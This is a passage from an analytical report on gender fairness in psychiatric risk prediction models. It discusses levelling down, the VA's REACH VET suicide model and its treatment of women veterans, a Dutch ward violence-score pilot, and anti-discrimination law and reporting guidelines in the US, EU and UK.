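At age 5, the gap between boys and girls almost disappeared, but mainly because the model missed more boys. At age 8, it closed because the model flagged more children of both sexes, which raised the false positive rate from 14% to 44% for boys and from 17% to 35% for girls. At ages 10 and 12, the gap grew. Averaged over the five ages, accuracy fell from 63% to 60% for boys and stayed at about 60% for girls. The models had little accuracy to lose, since guessing would give 50%.

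Neutral pronouns failed, but an earlier study, *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction* (Sogancioglu and Kaya, 2022), found significantly less bias in recognising depression after adding copies of its training texts with the gender words swapped. Swapping gives the model the same description for a man and a woman, so it learns that gender makes no difference. Replacing "she" with "they" leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and that text may still differ between girls and boys. Ive and colleagues object that swapping can create patients with unrealistic symptoms. The two experiments also used different texts and models, so they do not establish which method is better.

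### Levelling down

Suppose a model detects 80% of men's crises and 60% of women's. A developer could close the gap by detecting 80%, 70% or 60% of both, and these options would look equally good in a report that gave only the size of the gap. But the last option detects fewer of men's crises without detecting any more of women's. This is called levelling down, and most people find it hard to defend when it reduces someone's chance of care.

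Correcting a model can narrow the gap between groups by making predictions worse for one of them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the developer asks the computer to minimise the gap and worse predictions for one group are often the easiest way to do so. Cheong and colleagues point out that a model can score better on equal accuracy by becoming less accurate for the majority, and cite a 2022 study of anxiety prediction as an example. The results for five-year-olds in Cincinnati come close to this, since the share of missed cases rose by ten points for boys and fell by one for girls. The Utrecht paper reports the prejudice remover's loss of accuracy only for men and women together, so readers cannot tell which sex's predictions got worse.

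Correcting a model can also leave every group worse off. In the American study of heart disease, a strong penalty for unequal error rates lowered net benefit in all racial and ethnic groups. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah had already warned in a 2021 paper against applying fairness frameworks blindly in health care. Mosteiro and colleagues cite this warning and present their own work only as a demonstration.

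Feldman and colleagues argue that a corrected model may lose accuracy because it no longer copies unfair decisions. That could be true in Utrecht too. But developers could use this argument to excuse almost any loss of accuracy, so to rely on it they would need separate evidence, such as pharmacists' judgements of a sample of prescriptions with the patient's gender removed.

### Raising the group that does worse

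Many critics of levelling down accept that a gap is a problem but want to close it by improving results for the worse-off group. How much is lost in closing a gap depends on the method. In the invented hospital, the cruder model, which gave only high and low scores, detected 82.5% of the men's events and 55% of the women's, and Hardt and colleagues' lottery took flags away from high-scoring men.

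The hospital could keep the men's flags unchanged and flag low-scoring women at random until it found 82.5% of the women's events as well. It would have to flag about 550 more women, of whom about 28 would have the event and 522 would not. That is nearly 19 false alarms for each correct flag, far more than the four the hospital will accept.

Now suppose the hospital starts recording recent childbirth, and this identifies 100 of the 900 low-scoring women, 25 of whom will have the event. Flagging these 100 raises women's detection rate from 55% to 80% and adds three false alarms for each correct flag. Women's detection rate is then almost equal to men's, and all the men who were flagged before are still flagged.

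Dang and colleagues recommend collecting adequate data before trying any correction. In their results, the gap between men and women was far smaller in the two large datasets, with 86 and 143 predictors, than in LONGSCAN, with 23. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because the datasets also differed in their populations and definitions of depression. The obvious remedy for the video blogs is to stop cutting off their ends.

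*Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Edgcomb et al., 2026) gives more direct support. The study looked for visits related to suicide or self-harm among 3,828 children's emergency encounters. Combining structured data with a language model's reading of the notes gave more accurate results, which varied less between groups, than using diagnosis codes and the main complaint alone. The combined method's AUROC was 0.977 overall and at least 0.90 in all 20 demographic groups. But recognising an emergency from the notes written about it is much easier than predicting one months ahead, when the useful facts may not exist yet.

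If better data are not available, a hospital can add care instead of changing the model. Staff could briefly interview the 900 low-scoring women before discharge. If the interviews identified a third of the 45 who will have the event, the hospital would identify 70% of the women who will have it, up from 55%. The model's error rates would stay just as unequal, so an audit of the model alone would not show the improvement.

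## What a flag leads to: outreach or coercion

A model's errors mainly harm the people it misses if staff respond to a flag with a phone call offering help, but mainly harm the people it flags by mistake if staff respond with seclusion or a forced injection. A hospital therefore has to decide what staff will do with a flag before it can decide which errors to equalise between men and women.

The best threshold depends on how the benefit of a correct flag compares with the harm of a false one. If a service is willing to make 99 unnecessary calls to reach one patient in danger, it should call everyone with a risk above 1%. If it thinks secluding a harmless patient is as bad as failing to prevent an assault, it should seclude nobody with a risk below 50%.

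### Who gets a call from REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs the best-documented outreach programme of this kind, REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment). Since April 2017 its model has estimated every patient's suicide risk each month and flagged the top 0.1%, about 6,700 veterans. According to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), a 2015 prototype used 381 variables, which the Harvard researcher Ronald Kessler helped the department cut to 61. Those 61 include recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, certain medications and diagnoses such as depression.

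*Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides by John McCarthy, who works on suicide prevention at the department, describes what happens after a veteran is flagged. A coordinator at the local hospital sees the veteran's name on a dashboard and alerts a clinician, who reviews the veteran's care and gets in touch. In September 2021, clinicians tried to contact 99% of flagged veterans and reached 89% of those they tried. The calls have no script, but the caller usually explains that the veteran is at elevated risk, offers help and asks what would be useful.

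The department's own study, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, found that flagged veterans kept more outpatient appointments, made more safety plans, and had fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer documented suicide attempts. The real fall in attempts could be larger, because staff in closer contact with patients may record attempts they would otherwise have missed. But the study found no effect on deaths, and McCarthy reports that a later analysis found none either.

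Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, applied the original model to five months of records from 2018, with about 6.3 million patients in each. It flagged an average of 6,276 patients a month:

| Within 30 days | Suicide | Suicide or attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Events among all patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Events among flagged patients | 3.4 | 325 |
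| Share of flags that were correct | 0.05% | 5.2% |
| Share of events missed | 98.1% | 85.5% |

Flagged patients were 19 times as likely as others to die by suicide within the month, but the model missed about 176 of the approximately 179 patients who died. Even if it had flagged all of them, fewer than 3% of its 6,276 flags would have been correct.

### The dispute over women veterans

*Artificial Intelligence*, an investigation published in May 2024 by the Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, reported that the model's 61 variables included "divorced and male" and "widowed and male", but no such combination for women. These interaction terms let divorce or the death of a spouse raise a man's estimated risk without raising a woman's. The model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, although both are linked to suicide among women veterans. About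 one in three women and one in 50 men tell the department's clinicians that they experienced sexual trauma while serving.

The charity Disabled American Veterans had criticised the omission of sexual trauma two months earlier. The Markup's version of the same investigation, *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, adds that the model did not consider whether veterans were transgender. The department's researchers had found that transgender veterans died by suicide at twice the rate of other veterans.

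Part of the case against the model was that women veterans' suicide rate rose by 24% between 2020 and 2021. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA releases annual Veteran suicide prevention report analyzing 2001-2022 data* reports that the rate fell by 24.1% the following year, which would put the 2022 rate about 6% below the 2020 rate. The number of suicides among women veterans is small enough for the rate to swing widely, so the case against the model is better without the one-year rise.

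The department's director of suicide prevention, Matthew Miller, said that developers had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but that it was not among the most powerful predictors. Divorce and bereavement predicted suicide in men but not in women. A spokesperson said in Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* that the model prioritised the veterans at highest risk, not men, although "being male does have a positive value".

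### Why an important factor can predict poorly

Miller's reply is plausible, but it does not establish that the model served women well. Women accounted for 271 of the 6,407 veteran suicides in 2022, or 4%, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *2024 National Veteran Suicide Prevention Annual Report, Part 2*. Suppose a model detects 2% of suicides in each sex, and a new variable doubles this to 4% for women. Overall detection would rise only from 2% to 2.08%, so a developer who keeps the variables that most improve overall accuracy could easily discard this one.

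Underreporting also makes a risk factor look weaker. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans raised this objection. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* mentions anonymous surveys in which more than two in three women may have experienced military sexual trauma, twice the share who tell a clinician. If the trauma doubled a woman's suicide risk from 10 to 20 per 100,000, women with no recorded trauma would have an average risk of about 15, because half of them would be survivors. In the records, the trauma would then seem to raise risk by a third instead of doubling it.

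Some evidence from another high-risk group, veterans involved with the criminal justice system, supports the department's position. The original model had no variable for this involvement, yet Harris and colleagues found that these veterans made up 0.8% of patients and 11.8% of those flagged, presumably because other variables, such as past suicide attempts, reflected much of their risk. Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, then trained a model on this group alone and added four factors that clinicians had suggested, including family discord and severe pain. The model missed 52.7% of suicides and attempts without the new factors and 53.6% with them.

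The same could be true of sexual trauma, if depression diagnoses and earlier attempts already capture its effects. But veterans involved with the justice system are a small group with very high recorded risk, while women start with a lower estimate because of their sex. The experiment makes the department's argument more believable, but it did not test that argument for women.

Adding sexual trauma would help men as well as women. I.M. Matters' *Military sexual trauma linked with later suicide attempts, death by suicide* (2025) describes a study of more than five million veterans aged 50 and over. Among men, the share who attempted suicide was 12 percentage points higher for those who had experienced the trauma than for those who had not. Among women, it was six points higher. The department has roughly nine million patients, including more than 800,000 women. If one in three of the women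 and one in 50 of the men report the trauma, that is about 270,000 women and 160,000 men.

### The 2025 revision

The department began using a new version, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. It added military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as predictors and removed race and ethnicity. Developers had also considered pregnancy and conditions such as endometriosis. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* presents the new model, which has 650 predictors and uses 2016 to 2019 records from more than seven million veterans.

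A published summary of that paper describes the model's performance as "equitable" across demographic groups, but gives no figures for men and women. "Equitable" could mean calibrated estimates, similar detection rates or similar AUROCs. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* describes a separate research model that was well calibrated by sex. Calibration by sex can therefore be checked with the department's data, but this result is not evidence about how REACH VET 2.0 performs.

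*Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* lists race and ethnicity, but not sex, among the variables that the Department of Veterans Affairs removed from its suicide risk model. Being white had raised a veteran's estimated risk, so removing race needs a justification if the aim is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible. If fairness rules out using race despite its predictive value, the department needs a reason to treat sex differently. Hart, Lignou and Fazel discuss a similar question about age in *Health Justice, Resource Allocation, and Age in Suicide Risk Assessment*.

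### REACH VET under the three standards

Men's higher suicide rate is the main obstacle to equal prediction rates. In 2023, suicide rates were 37.8 per 100,000 for male veterans and 13.9 for female veterans, according to the American Legion (2026). If flags were proportional to those rates, women would get a call about 37% as often as men, far below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. With equal prediction rates, about 600 of the 6,700 monthly flags would go to women. The department refused to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans it flags, so outsiders cannot tell how far the number of women flagged by the original model was from 600.

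The usual argument for equal prediction rates, that the label reflects clinicians' biased decisions, is less convincing for suicide deaths than for involuntary admissions. Officials misclassify some suicides, and if they did so more often for women, the true gap between the sexes would be smaller than the recorded one. But misclassification of women's suicides would have to be very common to explain a nearly threefold difference.

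A better argument for flagging more women is that REACH VET has reduced recorded attempts but not deaths. If the programme's benefit is fewer attempts, the department should look for people likely to attempt suicide, and in most populations that group includes more women than a model trained on deaths would flag. Meerwijk and colleagues also favour training on attempts and deaths together, partly because surviving an attempt does lasting harm. Changing the outcome the model predicts would probably flag more women because of their needs, without fixing their share in advance.

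Equal error rates are a good standard for outreach, at least in the weaker version that compares only true positive rates. An unnecessary call does little harm, so the serious unfairness would be to miss a larger share of at-risk women than of at-risk men. But the department could hardly make this comparison for deaths. If women account for 4% of its patients' suicides, about 86 women die by suicide in a year, and a model that detected 1.9% of these deaths would flag one or two. The comparison is feasible for attempts, which number more than 2,000 a month.

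The department's defence takes the third position, that risk estimates should be accurate and one threshold should apply to everyone. On this view, a variable can acceptably raise men's estimates if men's risk really is higher. But the critics can use the same standard. A woman who has survived sexual trauma should get an estimate that matches her own risk, and a model without that information may give her the same estimate as a woman with an otherwise similar record and no trauma. The model included "divorced and male", which gave finer information about men, but left out factors that mostly affect women. This criticism is stronger than the complaint that the model favours men, because it does not require men and women to have equal risk or equal numbers of flags.

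The department would have to check calibration separately for women who report trauma and women who do not to answer this question. It said in 2024 that it had tested the original model to ensure fair risk estimates across key groups, but that general assurance is not enough to answer a question about one subgroup of women.

The programme also doesn't use a single risk threshold. According to McCarthy's slides, it flags the top 0.1% at each facility, so of two veterans with the same risk, one may be flagged and the other missed because the second attends a hospital with more high-risk patients. It also ranks people by risk, although those at highest risk may not benefit most from a call. More than 130,000 veterans had been flagged by late 2025. At roughly 6,700 flags a month, each must have appeared on the list about five times on average, and a fifth call to one veteran may help less than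 a first call to someone ranked lower.

### A violence score on two Dutch wards

A flag for violence can have very different consequences. In *Doubt or punish*, Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues (2024) followed a three-month pilot in two acute clinics at a Dutch psychiatric hospital. Each morning, staff received a spreadsheet that ranked patients by their predicted risk of violence over the next 24 hours. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as a warning.

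The hospital hoped the model would replace the Brøset Violence Checklist, on which nurses give a patient one point for each of six signs, such as confusion, irritability or verbal threats. A total of three or more calls for a plan to handle an attack, which can mean more sedation or isolation. The nurses disliked the checklist because they filled it in at the end of a shift, when they had usually dealt with any trouble. They also adjusted the scores. One patient who had kicked a door and thrown an ashtray scored six, enough for isolation under the protocol, but the nurses saw his behaviour as rebellion and lowered the score afterwards, though they did give him medication.

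The model learned from words in the nurses' notes. According to Carboni (2025), a doctoral thesis with a fuller account of the pilot, predictive words included "aggressive", "angry" and "colleague", the last probably because nurses approach an aggressive patient in pairs. Gender could affect the score through such words. If nurses fetched a colleague sooner for a large man than for a woman who behaved the same way, his notes would contain "colleague" more often and his predicted risk would rise.

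The label was also poor, because it came from incident reports that nurses rarely filed. The model therefore often learned from notes that described violence but were labelled as no incident. The data scientist who built the model knew this. She worried more about missing violent patients than about flagging harmless ones, as a developer of an outreach model might. During the pilot, the model gave a warning more than 500 times when the nurses' checklist score was below three.

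Staff never used the scores to make decisions. When a score surprised them, they assumed it was wrong and tried to work out why. One nurse suspected the model picked up "aggressive" from the phrase "not aggressive". He also pointed out that the patient with the highest score one day had simply asked to be kept apart from the group.

Carboni and colleagues conclude that a system designed to act before any warning signs appear will almost inevitably make care more punitive, because the only way to act on an unexplained warning is to sedate or isolate people earlier. The danger is real, but the pilot is limited evidence for it. The researchers did not check whether the model's warnings were right, so its 500 disagreements with the checklist cannot be counted as false alarms. The scores also changed no decisions, so nobody knows what staff would have done if they had trusted them.

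A ward could also respond to a warning by having a nurse sit and talk with the patient. Some staff found isolation troubling and hoped that earlier warnings would help them stop using it. A warning would then work more like outreach, and missing a patient would matter more. But this depends on having enough nurses. On an understaffed night shift, sedation may be the quickest response, so a warning meant to prompt support would lead to restriction instead. In several studies, men are more likely to be mechanically restrained. If warnings also led to restriction more often for men, the consequences for men and women would be unequal even if false positive rates were equal.

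### Should scores decide who gets care?

Some experts would not use risk scores to allocate care. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, advises against using risk tools to predict suicide or to decide who should be offered treatment. It tells clinicians to assess each person's needs and how to keep them safe.

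The case rests mainly on accuracy. Scimex (2025), a science news service, reports that Matthew Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of machine learning for suicide and self-harm and concluded that the models were too inaccurate for screening or for choosing high-risk people for help. A service can also do harm if it turns somebody away because of a low score. In the REACH VET data, about 176 of the 179 people who died in an average month had not been flagged, so a hospital that offered care only to flagged patients would have refused it to them. Equalising the errors between men and women would not solve this problem.

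REACH VET partly avoids this objection because it adds care for flagged veterans without withdrawing it from others. Suicidal patients without a flag still receive the care that the department's guidelines require. But staff time is limited, so time spent on one flagged veteran can leave less for another patient. Coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue veterans who did not respond. Kessler, who helped to build the model, thinks the department could reach three times as many people who go on to die by suicide, at the same cost, by concentrating on recently hospitalised veterans and using a different model to choose among them.

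Supporters of risk models reply that clinicians must choose whom to help with or without a model, and that clinicians' usual methods also fail. McCarthy notes that in one analysis, 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts. But that screen was a single questionnaire item, and a clinician who knows the patient may do better.

Judgements of dangerousness may also be biased. Psychiatric News' *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024) describes a study in which patients who arrived at an emergency department with police were more likely to be rated high-risk for violence. Their behaviour could explain some of this, but a police escort might also make a patient look more dangerous than he is. In the Dutch clinics, the nurses' willingness to doubt a score protected a patient from isolation. This discretion could be unfair if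 nurses doubted high scores more readily for women than for men.

To find out whether flags lead to outreach or coercion, a hospital would need to compare clinicians who see the scores with clinicians who don't, and record who gets help and who gets restrained in each group, separately for men and women. Listing either side's failures cannot settle the question. The evaluations of REACH VET come closest to this comparison, but they measure the effects of a whole outreach programme and do not show whether a simpler rule, such as calling everyone who has recently left a psychiatric ward, would have worked as well.

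The accuracy objection is much stronger against coercion than against outreach. When 19 of every 20 flagged veterans neither attempt suicide nor die by it in the following month, most of the outreach calls are unnecessary but do little harm. Detaining all 20 to prevent one attempt would be very hard to justify. A flag raised for outreach can also influence a later decision about coercion, because staff record their response to a REACH VET flag in the veteran's file. A doctor considering involuntary admission may read that a model once put the patient in the top 0.1% for predicted risk.

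## What law and guidance require

The main anti-discrimination laws and AI rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not prescribe a fairness measure for comparing men and women, and neither do the main reporting guidelines for medical prediction models. The laws forbid two kinds of discrimination, and some corrections that make a model look fairer, such as a lower threshold for women, can count as discrimination.

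### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute such as sex. In Britain and the EU, good intentions are no defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim for free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords ruled that it had discriminated against the man because of his sex.

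Indirect discrimination happens when a rule applies to everyone but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. Suppose a clinic offers follow-up only on weekday mornings, and more women than men miss it because they are looking after children. The clinic would have to show that the timetable was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The American equivalent is disparate impact, the basis of the ruling against the employer in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*

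A hospital can justify indirect sex discrimination in this way, but British and EU law allow direct sex discrimination only under specific exceptions. It therefore matters which kind a model's critics can prove.

### How the two ideas apply to a risk model

Suppose a flag leads to the offer of a crisis plan, and a man and a woman have identical records apart from their sex:

| Model | Man's estimate | Woman's estimate | Who gets the offer | Main legal risk |
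|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex, threshold of 20% | 22% | 18% | The man | Direct discrimination against the woman |
| Omits sex, threshold of 20% | 20% | 20% | Both | Indirect discrimination, if the model flags few women overall |
| Uses sex, thresholds of 20% for men and 15% for women | 22% | 18% | Both | Direct discrimination against other men, whose estimates are between 15% and 20% |

With the model that uses sex, the woman would have got the offer if her record had listed her as male. The hospital could reply that direct discrimination requires a comparison between people in similar situations, and that her risk is lower than the man's. But her estimated risk is lower partly because of other women's outcomes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected this kind of reasoning for pensions. The city had made female employees pay more into their pension fund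 because women live longer on average. The Court ruled that employment law protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man.

The model that omits sex treats these two patients identically, but it may still flag 15% of women and 20% of men across the hospital. If it does, the hospital would need evidence that the model flags patients who benefit from a crisis plan, and that no equally useful model would disadvantage women less. Evidence that clinicians overlook women in need would weaken the hospital's case, because the model was trained on those clinicians' decisions.

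A model can also infer a patient's sex from other data. British courts have treated the use of a proxy as direct discrimination when it matches the protected group exactly, as pension age did for a couple aged 61. The word "woman" in clinical notes matches sex much less closely, so a claim based on it would more likely be for indirect discrimination.

Separate thresholds are the hardest to defend. If the threshold is 15% for women and 20% for men, a man with an estimate of 18% gets no offer, although a woman with the same estimate does. The hospital's best defence would be that the model understates women's risk. If it does so by five percentage points, a woman with an estimate of 15% has the same actual risk as a man with an estimate of 20%, so the two thresholds treat equal risks equally. A hospital that lowered the women's threshold only to flag as many women as men would not have this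 defence.

All this assumes that a flag is an advantage. If it leads to seclusion, the flagged patient is the one with a complaint.

### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools". The HHS Office for Civil Rights defined these tools to include paper flowcharts and AI that predicts a patient's risk. The rule applies only to programmes that HHS funds or runs, so it does not cover the suicide model at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

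Since July 2024 the rule has banned hospitals from discriminating through the use of such a tool. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure sex or another protected attribute, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

In judging what is reasonable, officials would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice, according to *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations. The letter suggests, but does not require, asking vendors which inputs a tool uses, testing whether the output changes with a patient's recorded sex, letting staff override the tool and auditing its performance in real use.

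The letter describes race as a "more suspect" input, and age as one that is more likely to have a clinical purpose and may need little mitigation, but it does not classify sex in this way. Sex could fit either description, since it is a good reason to adjust a clozapine dose but a poor reason to assume that a shouting patient is dangerous. A hospital would have to justify the use of sex in each model separately.

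The rule may also encourage developers to delete the sex field, because the duties to identify and reduce risks apply only to tools with inputs that measure a protected attribute. The general ban would still apply, but nobody would have a specific duty to look for a problem. Deleting the field can make risk estimates less accurate and may leave much of the difference between men and women in place. It is also unclear whether the duties would apply to a model like the Danish one if it had no sex field, since the numbers it derives from clinical notes may indicate a patient's sex without being designed to measure it.

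In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, ruling that HHS had exceeded its authority by extending the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The court left the rule on decision tools in place, and an HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the regulations remain in force. Hospitals must therefore still look for discrimination between men and women, but HHS can no longer enforce the provisions that protected transgender patients from discrimination based on gender identity.

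HHS may yet change the rule. The government's July 2026 regulatory agenda included a new proposal on Section 1557, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). HHS had not published the text at that point, but the Center, an advocacy group, expected it to change the wording on sex discrimination.

### The retreat from disparate impact

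President Trump's executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law or regulation to the extent that it includes disparate-impact liability. The order covers sex as well as race. Its main argument is that people who fear being sued over unequal results will balance groups by number, and so treat individuals differently because of their race or sex. Critics of equal prediction rates make a similar argument about models.

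An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, but agencies can change their own regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, and HHS did the same in July 2026. Title VI covers race, colour and national origin, not sex. LeadingAge notes in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) that the HHS change applies only to Title VI and that other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, still recognise disparate impact.

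The law on sex discrimination in health care was uncertain even before the order. Section 1557 takes its ban on sex discrimination from Title IX, a law about education, and courts have disagreed about whether patients can use it to sue over disparate impact. For now, a model that omits sex and flags fewer women probably puts a hospital at less risk of federal action than a model with a separate threshold for each sex.

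Audits still have some legal importance. HHS will continue to consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination under Title VI. If it took the same approach to sex, a large unexplained gap between men and women could support a case, especially if the hospital knew about the gap and had no clinical reason for it.

State hospitals are government bodies, so the Constitution also requires them to have a strong reason for treating men and women differently. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. According to the state's figures, police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. Although the men's rate was 11 times as high, the Court considered sex too poor a guide to drunk driving to justify the law,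 since 98% of the men had not been arrested.

A risk model is easier to defend than the Oklahoma law in Craig v. Boren, which let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men, because the model combines sex with many facts about the individual. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a similar argument for using sex in reoffending scores. Neither case concerned health care, where doctors often have biological reasons to treat men and women differently.

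### Insurance premiums and health care in the EU

The EU's main law on sex discrimination in services is Directive 2004/113. Under its preamble, differences in health care that result from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination, because the patients are not in comparable situations. That would cover caution about prescribing valproate to a woman who could become pregnant. It is less clear that it would cover a model that predicts a higher risk of violence for men, since the cause of that difference may not be physical.

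The directive originally let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged this exemption, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2011, with effect from December 2012.

In *Test-Achats*, the Court objected that the exemption had no time limit, and so worked against the directive's own aim of equal premiums. The ruling is sometimes read more broadly, as a ban on using sex in any prediction, but the Court did not decide whether a hospital may use sex to estimate a patient's need for care. The ruling still gives developers reason to doubt that accurate statistics are enough to make the use of sex lawful.

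Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, an insurer may charge more for a car with a large engine, even if more men than women drive such cars, because engine size affects the risk in its own right. It may not use a driver's height or weight, which would mostly serve to identify men. By the same reasoning, a psychiatric model could use heavy drinking as a predictor of violence even if more men than women drink heavily, but a predictor that mainly reveals the patient's sex would be harder to defend.

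### The AI Act and sensitive data

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for triaging emergency patients and most AI medical devices that an outside body must check before sale. A psychiatric risk model sold to hospitals as medical software would usually be one of these devices.

Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. This is required especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, such as when a model makes staff readier to detain men and then learns from those detentions. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom hospitals will use the system.

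The Act requires developers to document the metrics they used to check for potentially discriminatory effects and, where appropriate, to tell users how well the system performs for specific groups. It does not specify which metrics to use, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed that most of the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to medical devices. Developers therefore need to check the latest consolidated text before relying on the original dates.

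Checking a model for bias requires data about the groups it might treat unfairly, and European privacy law restricts some of these data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Sex is not a special category, so only the ordinary rules apply to it. But an audit also needs diagnoses and admissions, which are health data and therefore get the extra protection.

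The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also limit access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This provision matters more for audits by ethnicity than for audits by sex. It could also matter for transgender patients, because a record of gender-related treatment is health data.

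### The duty to check in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 bans direct and indirect sex discrimination by organisations that provide services, including hospitals. It also allows "positive action", meaning proportionate steps to overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic or to meet a group's different needs. A hospital could try to defend a lower threshold for women on this basis. It would need reason to think that women were missing out on care because of their sex, and would have to show that the lower threshold was proportionate. Evidence that clinicians overlook women in need would support this defence much more than a difference in flag rates would.

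Public bodies have a further duty to consider how their policies affect equality. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a case about cameras that compared faces in a crowd with a watch list. The police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court ruled that this did not excuse the police.

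The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased, because the police breached the duty by failing to check. An NHS trust that buys a risk model could breach the same duty if it accepts a vendor's general assurance of fairness. The court did not specify which fairness measure the police should have used, so a trust would have to choose one that suits what its staff do when the model flags a patient.

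In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex. A gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal sex for many other purposes, does not change it for this Act. Transgender people are still protected from discrimination based on gender reassignment. They can also claim sex discrimination if someone treats them badly because of their perceived sex.

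Hospital records may not match the legal definition, because their single field may hold a patient's gender instead of their sex. A transgender woman whose record is marked female counts as a woman in most audits, but as a man when a British court compares the treatment of the sexes. This affects so few patients that the overall comparison would rarely change. To check how a model treats these patients, a trust would need separate fields for sex and gender identity, with safeguards for patients who do not want to disclose either.

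### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist. Researchers who follow it should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups, and explain any steps they took to make the model fair. They choose the subgroups and fairness measures themselves.

Its questions about the outcome label may be more useful in psychiatry. Researchers should state whether they assessed the outcome the same way across sociodemographic groups and, if the assessment involved subjective judgement, describe the people who made it. For a model of involuntary admission, a full answer would have to consider whether clinicians apply the same standard to men and women.

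STANDING Together, a set of 29 international recommendations published in 2024, concentrates on the data. It recommends that creators of health datasets describe who is included, who is missing, how they recorded attributes such as sex or gender, and any known biases. It also recommends that developers who use the data identify groups at risk of harm in advance and compare the model's performance for them. Following this advice would have prevented the Ontario study's confusion of "other" with "intersex".

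Neither guideline is law, though a journal can require compliance for publication. Researchers can also follow them and still leave important questions unanswered, as Perfalk and colleagues did by comparing only AUROC between men and women.
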